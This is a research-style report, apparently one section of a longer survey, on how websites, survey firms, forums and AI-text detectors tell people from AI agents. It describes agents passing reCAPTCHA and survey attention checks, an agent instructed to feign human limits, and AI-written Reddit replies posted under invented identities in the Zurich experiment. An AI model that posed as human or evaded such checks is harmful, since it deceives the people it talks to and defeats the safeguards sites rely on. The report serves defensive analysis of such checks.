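The established browser in the experiment had an older account, more cookies and a longer history, so it is unclear which of these raised the score. The team tested only desktop Chrome, on its own pages. It also tested no human visitors, and a person with a new account might score well above 0.1 because of natural mouse movement. These limits do not weaken the main result that v3 gave near-perfect scores to automated sessions.

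Some agents meet v3's condition without trying to deceive. Of the agents that Ousat and colleagues tested unmodified, only one passed v3 consistently. It ran as an extension inside a person's ordinary signed-in browser. A customer who pays a bill through such an agent looks to v3 much like one who pays by hand.

### Why the vendors' benchmarks disagree

Companies that sell bot detection have run their own tests, with widely different results. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, which promotes the company's own check, describes a demonstration with a single agent, OpenAI's Operator. Operator got a high human score from v3, although it clicked the exact centre of buttons and repeatedly pasted its text.

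Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five systems on 150 automated sessions each and found detection rates from 33% to 87%. reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha did better than Turnstile, which was in the bottom two. Only a third of the sessions came from AI agents, and the rest came from simpler scripts and browser automation tools, so a system could do fairly well overall and still miss agents. v3 did miss ChatGPT's agent on a sign-up form. The browser probably matters too, since in *Broken Gates* changing only the browser raised an agent's score from 0.1 to at least 0.7. A detection rate for v3 therefore means little without a description of the agent's browser.

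Roundtable counted a session as detected whenever hCaptcha set a puzzle that the agent did not solve, and many agents refused to try. Roundtable therefore calls hCaptcha's result an upper bound.

Resemble AI, another vendor, found that six existing tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised agents, while its own caught at least 98.8%. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, points out that the company gave neither a sample size nor the rate at which its tool mistook people for agents. Roundtable, whose own product also came first in its test, acknowledges that it did not measure false positives. On detection rate alone, a check that flagged every visitor would have outscored both companies' products.

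### What it costs to look like a customer

Ousat and colleagues argue from their results that a site can rely only on signals its ordinary visitors can supply, because otherwise it turns those visitors away. But an attacker can also obtain any signal that millions of ordinary people can supply, and needs to obtain a reusable one only once. Raising the score required to pass does not help, since the agents already scored as high as genuine users.

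The argument is right about access but does not fully settle the cost per use. If an account costs A and works n times before it is rejected, each use costs A ÷ n. A $5 account would cost a twentieth of a cent per use over 10,000 uses, but 25 cents per use over 20. Ousat and colleagues found no added cost over several hundred logins to a small test site. An attack on a bank might involve hundreds of thousands of logins, and they did not test how long an account would keep its good score at that volume. Defenders can try to make accounts more expensive or reject them after fewer uses.

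Device attestation raises A. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a phone or computer, and the device uses the key to prove what software it is running. Ousat and colleagues recommend tying a site's verdict to the device. An attacker who then moves an account to another machine loses the benefit of the verdict, and must buy more devices to look like more people. Attestation does not establish that a person is present, because an agent on its owner's laptop also runs on a genuine device.

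Attestation also gives manufacturers power over who can use the web. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, objects that manufacturers would decide which systems qualify and websites would decide which browsers to admit. It argues that Web Environment Integrity, a proposal Google abandoned in 2023, could have made building a new browser virtually impossible.

In April 2026 Google introduced Cloud Fraud Defense, the successor to reCAPTCHA. After suspicious activity, such as a risky order, it can ask a visitor to scan a QR code with a phone. Android phones need Google Play services for this check, and Google-free versions of Android normally lack them, according to heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA*. Google describes the phone check as experimental and offers visual and audio puzzles to people who can't complete it, but a bot can choose those puzzles too.

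Mozilla argues that most harm from bots comes from volume, so a site does not need to know who its visitors are if it can rate-limit each account. The limit has to be tied to something scarce, such as a phone number or a paid subscription, or an attacker will create new accounts. Like puzzles, these limits deter bulk abuse but do little against an agent that needs to get in only once.

Revocation, which withdraws an account's good standing after abuse, also lowers n. Someone has to recognise the abuse first, which is harder when each visit looks normal. If the account was stolen, its owner also loses that good standing.

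Cloudflare's Precursor system, launched in 2026, tracks mouse movements and keyboard timing throughout a session (InfoQ, *Cloudflare's Precursor Detects Bots and AI Agents Through Continuous Behavioral Analysis*, 2026). Cloudflare argues in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that imitating a person across many pages costs bot developers more than passing a single test. If so, an established account would no longer be enough to pass.

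How much more effort this takes is uncertain. Ousat and colleagues cite earlier research in which programs learned to imitate human mouse movements and timing and evaded v3 up to 99.6% of the time, though one program needed months of training. Behavioural checks also most easily catch agents that don't try to look human, even though those agents may well be working openly for a customer.

### People who look like bots

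The same signals cause false positives. According to Mozilla, people who browse in a private window, use a VPN (a service that hides their network address) or turn on protection against fingerprinting run into registration walls, block pages and repeated CAPTCHAs. Each of these tools removes evidence that the checks rely on, so people look more like bots the better they protect their privacy.

Others may look suspicious without having tried to hide anything. An office, a school or all the customers of a VPN may share one network address, so one person's abuse can damage the reputation of everyone using it, and a limit per address treats them all as one visitor. People with new accounts lack the history that appeared to determine v3's result in *Broken Gates*. People who use assistive software may move between fields without a mouse or dictate a paragraph that appears on the page all at once.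 A behavioural check could mistake either for automation, but neither *Broken Gates* nor the benchmarks by Roundtable and Resemble AI measured how often that happens.

A false positive from an invisible check can also be harder to fix than a failed puzzle. Someone who fails a CAPTCHA knows it and can usually try again, but a user with a low score may see only a payment that won't go through, with no hint that the browser was the reason.

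There is no good figure for how many people this affects. In a University of Bamberg study, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) used automated browsers to make 40,000 visits to the homepages of 10,000 popular sites. Their block rates therefore measure how often sites blocked machines and do not measure false positives, although Osmonbekov cited them as misfires on real traffic.

In the Bamberg study, blocking varied widely with the network a site used. Among sites on Cloudflare's network, 37.0% blocked at least one of the four automated browsers, compared with 5.1% of those on Google's. If the rate of mistaking people for bots varies as much, someone with an unusual browser could have trouble on one shop's site and none on another's.

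These checks collect data from all visitors, including those who pass. Google recommends running reCAPTCHA v3 in the background of ordinary pages as well as on forms, because it works best with more context. Google can then receive data about visits in which nobody signs in or buys anything. Cloudflare stopped using reCAPTCHA in 2020, partly because of the data relationship with Google, according to Rijo. Mozilla reports that when people withhold the data, many sites ask them to give an email address, log in or turn off their VPN, so they often end up giving away more.

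### Anonymous tokens

Privacy Pass, a protocol from 2018, tries to reduce both challenges and tracking. A browser passes a check once, for example by solving a CAPTCHA, and receives a batch of tokens from an issuer. It can later redeem a token on another site to skip the challenge there. Even if the issuer and the site compare records, they cannot link the token to the check the browser passed to get it.

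In the original design, this works by disguising the token before the issuer approves it:

1. The browser picks a random number x and uses a public function H to turn it into H(x), a member of a mathematical group.
2. It picks a second random number r and sends the issuer only H(x)^r.
3. The issuer raises this to its secret power k and returns H(x)^(rk).
4. The browser undoes r and is left with H(x)^k, which it could not have computed without the issuer.

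To spend the token, the browser reveals x and proves that it has H(x)^k. Anyone who holds k can check the proof, but the issuer did not see x when it issued the token, and the random r hides which request the token came from. The issuer must use the same k for everyone, because using a different k for one person would make that person's tokens identifiable.

A token shows that someone passed a check, but not who is using it. An agent could use its owner's tokens, and a solver service could collect tokens to sell, so issuers have to limit the supply. Apple's Private Access Tokens, which use Privacy Pass, do this by giving each attested device a limited batch. Mozilla praises their privacy but objects that if sites came to depend on them, people would need expensive hardware from a few manufacturers to access the web.

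In June 2026, Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify announced a more open scheme called Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT. It was not live at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026). In Mozilla's design, any site could vouch for people who have something scarce, such as a subscription or an account in good standing, by giving them an anonymous token. The browser would exchange the token for a credential with a hidden balance. A site could raise or lower the balance according to the visitor's behaviour without learning the amount or recognising the visitor elsewhere. It could also refuse to renew the credential after abuse, whereas ordinary Privacy Pass tokens are much harder to withdraw one at a time.

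An agent could carry its user's credential, and the user would bear the consequences of what the agent did. PACT would therefore mostly check whether a visitor has stayed within an allowance, instead of whether the visitor is human.

A site cannot see who vouched for a visitor, so it must give all newcomers the same starting allowance, in practice one low enough for the least reliable issuer it accepts. It is also unclear which sites would qualify to vouch for visitors. The announcement mentioned sites with "strong knowledge of personhood", and TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) notes that nobody has settled what that will mean in practice. Someone for whom no accepted site will vouch would go back to solving CAPTCHAs or creating accounts.

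## AI participants in online surveys and forums

Survey firms and forums can judge visitors by what they write as well as by how their browsers behave. A forum member may notice that a reply sounds wrong, and a survey can include a question meant to expose a machine. Both methods work only if language models differ from people in ways that show in a short exchange.

### A five-minute conversation

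Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested whether ordinary people can tell a person from an AI system in a text conversation. In each game, a judge messaged two witnesses at once, one a person and the other an AI system, and both tried to seem human. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They took turns as judge and witness, and played 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

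OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played under two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and included some recent news. The persona set also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4o, an older model, had only the basic set. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, tested whether the judges could spot any machine at all. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the AI system for the human.

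| System | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if judges do no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Turing's own criterion was whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine as with a man imitating a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70% in Turing's prediction was not a pass mark.

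Both models passed when given the persona, and judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human almost three times in four. Among the students, both models clearly failed when given the basic instructions. A chatbot that is easy to recognise in its usual manner may therefore be much harder to recognise with better instructions.

A program can beat real people at this game because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write. The human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play a slangy teenager. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

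Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were right most often when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, though the people who tried this may have been better judges. Judges who often used chatbots did no better than the others.

The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a study with new participants and a 15-minute limit. In 396 games, judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, LLaMa-3.1 with the persona 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had, but the model and the time limit both changed, so it is unclear whether the longer conversation helped the judges. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a similar test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. Judges were right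 in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. This is too few games to rule out that the judges had a modest ability to tell humans from AI.

These experiments did not test experts, judges with money at stake or hours-long conversations. They also measured how human a system seemed rather than how intelligent it was. For example, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA.

### Trick questions

Many online surveys pay a small sum for each completed questionnaire, which gives people a reason to have a program fill them in. Researchers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch respondents who click without reading. These checks also stopped simple bots. A language model processes the whole question and can follow the instruction as a careful person would, so it passes.

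A shibboleth is something that only members of a group get right, such as the pronunciation of a word. A reverse shibboleth is a task that is easy for a language model but very hard for most people, such as writing a program in Fortran or reciting the US Constitution. A good answer suggests that the respondent is a machine, but the test fails if the model declines to answer.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested an AI agent that posed as respondents of different ages, incomes and levels of education. The agent faced 20 attention checks 300 times each and made 10 errors, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also faced reverse shibboleths, tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people. Because it was instructed to imitate ordinary human limits, it declined 97.7% of them. It attempted a calculus problem most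 often, but only 11.7% of the time. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17.

The agent named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. But it scored 30.0% when posing as someone who had not finished high school and 95.5% when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree, so a single respondent's answers might not look odd.

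A few fake respondents can change which candidate leads in a close poll. If one candidate leads by 16 people in a poll of 1,600, or one percentage point, adding 17 fake respondents who all back the other candidate would reverse the lead, although they would make up only about 1% of the enlarged sample. Westwood did this calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had 1,599 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

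No one tampered with those polls, and the calculation assumes that the fake respondents get into the survey. They would need accounts with a survey firm, and the firm would have to select them. Westwood expects surveys that anyone can join to be the most vulnerable, and those that choose phone numbers or addresses at random to be safe.

### Getting into a survey panel

Survey firms responded that joining a panel, the pool of people a firm invites to surveys, is harder for an AI agent than answering the questions. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) describes one firm's checks on panel members. Members need a mobile number from a paid US carrier, and the firm compares their details with public records such as the voter file. It also checks their location, looks for inconsistent answers over time and limits how many surveys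 each person can take.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make the argument more general by distinguishing people who use a chatbot to help with answers, agents sent to a single survey, and agents that maintain a panel account without human help. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second and withheld the code others would need to check the results. PNAS, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, but the distinction is still fair.

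Even with enrolment checks, a member who joined honestly can have an agent answer the surveys, just as a customer can sign in to a site and then let an agent take over. But the checks would make it harder for one person to supply all seventeen respondents in the example.

### How many respondents are machines

A study funded by Prolific found little sign of agents in actual surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. In a trial, the tool had flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI chatbots and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot test the tool and that Prolific has a financial stake in the result.

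In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tests to 211 people who took the survey in person, so that they could measure false positives directly. Some tests were useless because many people failed them. Five worked, and none of these was an attention check. The best one flagged text that appeared too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. Two others hid an instruction in transparent text that a program reads but a person normally does not see. The remaining two were a multi-part reverse shibboleth and reCAPTCHA v3.

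The tests caught every commercial agent that worked alone, even when it had an improved version of Westwood's instructions. They caught OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas only two thirds of the time when a person helped it. Zhang and colleagues then gave the survey to 76 to 205 respondents on each of seven platforms.

| Source of respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|
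| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The last column may include people as well as agents. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of people, agents would make up about 4% of the Prolific sample and 40% of the MTurk sample. But people at home may be wrongly flagged more often, because they have more chance to paste text or look up answers than those tested in person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes earlier research in which the psychologist Litman found that apparent bots were often people abroad who knew little English and took surveys for money.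 Disabled respondents could also fail while answering honestly, for example if a screen reader speaks the hidden text aloud.

The MTurk results range from 16% to 41%, partly because the studies used different tests and Prolific's study took only respondents with high approval ratings. Many of the responses that Prolific's tool flagged probably came from old-fashioned scripts, since they were poor and chatbots outperformed people on most measures. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

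Even the better platforms' figures don't rule out enough fake respondents to change the result of a close poll. A fake share of 1% can reverse a one-point lead, but the tests wrongly fail more than 1% of humans, so a pollster could not tell from the failure rate whether there were any fakes. Excluding everyone who fails would still remove most of them.

One agent evaded all the tests. Its designer knew the tests in advance and could practise on the survey, but did not try to get past reCAPTCHA. The agent cost $6.23 to run per survey, which paid $1, and took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would earn money this way. But someone who wants to sway a poll does not need to make a profit. Running 52 fake respondents at that price would cost about $324, plus the cost of building the agent and getting the accounts.

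A more common problem may be people who take the survey themselves but get a chatbot to write some of the answers. In one Prolific sample from 2024 that Westwood cites, 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI on open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% copied or pasted on a page with such a question. Not all of them were using AI, since people also copy and paste for other reasons.

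### The experiment on r/changemyview

Forums have fewer defences than surveys, because members write freely and nobody gives them test questions. Researchers from the University of Zurich used this to run an unannounced experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Willison (2025) reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the team posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025.

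Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas. For some replies, a second language model first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. These tailored replies reportedly changed minds 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with about 3% for human commenters.

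The 137 deltas from 1,783 comments work out to 7.7%, so the higher percentages must have been calculated from a different count, perhaps of discussions instead of comments. If the human percentage was calculated from yet another count, the apparent sixfold advantage could be much too large. The researchers never published the study, so there is no final paper to check. Tailored and generic replies had similar rates, which suggests that guessing personal details added little.

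Users reportedly did not notice the AI accounts. This is weaker evidence than Jones and Bergen's, because nobody had asked the users to look for machines, and the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. It still suggests that a forum can't rely on its members to report AI accounts.

The team told the moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Much of the anger concerned the invented identities, which included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", as Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, and sent the researchers formal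 legal demands. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research also condemned the experiment in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. According to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they argued that the topic's importance to society made the study necessary "even if it meant disobeying the rules". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. The university later promised to review how it assesses such projects.

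The moderators disputed that the study was necessary. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting on people who had not consented, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The researchers could therefore have studied persuasion without a secret experiment. Testing whether people would notice AI accounts unprompted does require secrecy, but the researchers could have done that without inventing a history of sexual assault.

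### What Reddit now checks

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would label permitted automated accounts and require suspicious accounts to show that a human runs them, according to PPC Land (2026). Signals such as posting speed can trigger the check, which Reddit says will be rare. Accounts that fail may be restricted.

Reddit's check for human users began with methods that run on the user's own device, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. One is a passkey, a login key that the owner unlocks with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Reddit also said it would look at outside services, and would use government ID only where it must. Its aim, as quoted by Biometric Update, is to confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person ..."

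That aim does not cover who writes the posts, and Reddit's rules allow people to write with AI. Novaknown therefore seems right to argue that the Zurich accounts would have passed, since each had a researcher behind it. A passkey also would not have revealed that one team ran dozens of accounts, because it does not show whether two accounts belong to different people. Credentials such as World ID are meant to prevent this by limiting each person to one.

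Reddit's AI systems also stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026). It is unknown how much spam they miss, and removed accounts can be replaced for about nine cents each, the price at which Novaknown found new ones on sale in November 2026.

### Moltbook and the opposite problem

Moltbook, a network much like Reddit that opened in early 2026, tried to admit only AI agents, which were supposed to run on an assistant program called OpenClaw. Posts in which agents seemed to found a religion or plot against humanity soon drew worldwide attention. Huamani (2026) noted in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that people could join in by pretending to be AI. A researcher at the security company Tenable did so with a small program that posted under several new accounts, and no one seemed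 to notice.

To verify an agent on Moltbook, its owner posted a code from the site on their own social media account, according to The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*. This connected the agent to a person but did not show that a machine had written its posts. It also did not stop one person from having many agents. Roytburg (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook advertised, an average of 88 each.

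Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to detect human involvement. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent left alone tends to post in a steady rhythm, which a person's prompts interrupt. By this measure, people had driven the overwhelming majority of the viral stories. However, a person can easily evade this test by scheduling posts at regular intervals.

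A harder entrance test would not have solved the problem. Moltbook could have set a task that only a machine can finish in time, but a person can have a machine do the task and then write the post by hand. It could have required that a language model write the post, but a person can tell the model what to write. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage from MIT Technology Review that describes even the bots' own posts as "more puppetry than autonomy", because people had set up the agents and told them how to behave.

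## AI-text detectors, their accuracy and how paraphrasing defeats them

An AI-text detector examines only the finished text, such as a student's essay, whereas other tests can record how a survey respondent types or look at a browser's history. Two kinds of detector work without a watermark. Statistical detectors measure how predictable the text is to a language model, while trained classifiers learn from examples how human and machine writing differ.

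### Measuring how predictable a text is

The basic statistical measure is perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of L tokens,

log PPL = −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

where PPL is the perplexity and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after seeing the ones before it.

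If each word in "The kettle is boiling" is one token and the model gives the four words probabilities of 1/8, 1/512, 1/4 and 1/4, the product is 1/65,536. The perplexity is the fourth root of 65,536, or 16, the same as if the model had been choosing among 16 equally likely words each time. If the sentence ended with "singing" instead, at a probability of 1/1,024, the perplexity would be 64.

Language models tend to produce likely words, so a simple detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold. But perplexity also depends on the subject, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the reply had a perplexity well above the average for human writing. The words were predictable given the request, but a detector doesn't have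 access to the request. Simple detectors also wrongly flag people who write in plain, common words, including many who write in a second language.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, looked instead at what happens to the probability when the wording changes slightly. A model's own text tends to sit near a local peak, where almost any small change makes it less likely. Human text has no such tendency, so a change may make it more or less likely. DetectGPT checks for a peak as follows:

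1. It blanks out random two-word stretches until they cover 15% of the passage.
2. A second model fills in the blanks. Repeating this produces 100 variants of the passage.
3. The suspected source model gives a log probability to the original and to each variant.
4. DetectGPT subtracts the variants' average from the original's score and divides by a measure of how much the variants' scores vary. A large result suggests that the source model wrote the passage.

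DetectGPT's score estimates the curvature of the model's log probability around the passage. Mitchell and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On fake news articles written by the model GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of its kind. But it works best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, and ChatGPT did not provide them.

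Binoculars, a detector built by Hans and colleagues, needs no access to the source model. It uses two similar open models and divides the text's log perplexity by its log cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. This estimates how surprising a machine's continuation would be at each point in the text. An unusual topic, such as a capybara astrophysicist, raises both quantities, so their ratio can still be low. An AI-written passage on that topic scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it. In tests on models of that period, it caught over 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones.

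The assumption behind perplexity-based detectors may be holding less well as models change. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested two of these detectors on rewrites that 2026 models had produced in a typical AI style. The AUROCs were 0.37 and 0.39, where guessing would give 0.5, so the detectors more often rated the human text as more machine-like than the AI rewrites.

### Learning from matched pairs

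A trained classifier learns to tell AI text from human text by studying examples of both. The examples need to differ only in who wrote them, or the classifier may learn to recognise a topic or a length instead. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company Pangram makes such pairs. For each human text, a language model writes a "mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length. The mirror of a restaurant review, for instance, covers the same restaurant and gives the same number of stars.

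Most of these pairs were easy for the classifier, and adding more easy ones improved it little. Pangram therefore ran the first version over a large pool of human writing and added the texts it wrongly flagged to the training set, along with a mirror of each. Repeating this focuses training on the writers whose work the classifier is most likely to flag wrongly.

Turnitin, which many universities use to check submitted work, also has a trained classifier. GPTZero seems to combine a trained classifier with statistical measures. Hans and colleagues describe it as tuned to detect ChatGPT, while the research group Epoch AI says it relies on perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across a text.

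### What audits have found

Early AI-text classifiers were inaccurate. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that, by the company's figures, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. In a class where one essay in ten was AI-written, about three quarters of the essays it flagged would have been the students' own work. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

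Commercial detectors had become much better by the time Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of them and an open-source one for *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. The two University of Chicago economists collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, when no chatbot could have written them. About half were extracts from novels, averaging 967 words. The rest were résumés (790 words on average), news articles (460), blog posts (199), restaurant reviews (133) and Amazon reviews (80). GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then each wrote a counterpart to every passage.

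The table shows the error rates when a detector flags any passage that scores 0.5 or more out of 1. The range in the last column runs from the detector's lowest miss rate on any one model's text to its highest.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

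Originality.ai does better in the paper's headline figures, missing at most 4.5% of any model's passages in any genre. But for those figures Jabarian and Imas chose a separate threshold for each detector and genre, using the same passages they then scored. Customers do not know in advance which passages are AI-written, so the fixed-threshold results are a better guide to the accuracy they would get. RoBERTa, trained on output from the much older GPT-2, missed few AI passages only because it flagged nearly every passage.

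Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution choose a detector by first setting a policy cap, the largest share of human writers it is willing to flag. The institution would run each detector on text it knows people wrote, adjust the threshold until the detector flags no more than, say, 0.5% of that text, and then compare how much AI text each detector misses. This makes detectors comparable even though a score of 0.7 may mean different things on different products. Under the strictest cap, 0.01%, Pangram missed only about 1% of the text from most models. GPTZero and Originality.ai did badly under that cap and much better at 1%.

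This corpus of 1,992 passages is too small to verify a false-positive cap of 0.01%, because one mistake would already put the rate at 0.05%. Even if the detector made no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15% (at 95% confidence), or about 150 false accusations per 100,000 honest essays.

The cap also holds only for writing like the text used to set it. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, an October 2026 study of detectors on Kazakh, found that classifiers trained on Kazakh texts could still rank new texts well, but a threshold set on one body of human writing did not carry over to another. The study also found that one widely downloaded detector that had not been trained on Kazakh flagged 81.4% of human passages as AI-written.

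AI-text detectors still catch nearly all text that newer models write from a short prompt. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt was only a short request, such as to write a story about a lost dog, each detector missed at most two of 297 passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages as AI, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction.

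The detectors missed more AI text when the models saw five passages by a real author and imitated the style. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's miss rate to 6%, still many times its rate on plain AI text.

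General-purpose models can now detect AI text too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave ten models about 36,000 documents and the same instructions, with no examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o had judged the authorship of prose correctly only 55% of the time, so asking a chatbot whether AI wrote something was close to useless in 2024 but no longer is. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, but the finding that a general model can match the company's product at a fraction of the price is hardly in Pangram's interest.

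These tests use text that researchers collected, often controlling its length and genre. University application essays written before ChatGPT's release are a more realistic check, because they show how often detectors falsely flag the kind of writing an admissions office receives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for both Pangram and GPTZero when only a verdict of "AI" counts. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted, so an office's false positive rate can depend heavily on which labels it treats as an accusation.

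Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin declined to make its service available for testing and gave a false positive rate of 4% for individual sentences. A later Turnitin paper gives a rate of 0.51% for whole documents, according to *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* by Pangram, a competitor. Pangram calculates that this rate would produce 500 false flags at a university that receives 100,000 papers a year, compared with four for its own product. Each company supplied the rate for its own detector.

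### The Workado case

Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission said the product "did no better than a coin toss", as quoted in the National Law Review. In an April 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

Workado said it had developed its detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's complaint, the model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing. An accuracy figure measured on academic text could have been correct without showing how well the detector worked on blog posts.

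Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI crackdown continues* reports that the FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025. The order bars the company from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, but it does not set a minimum accuracy.

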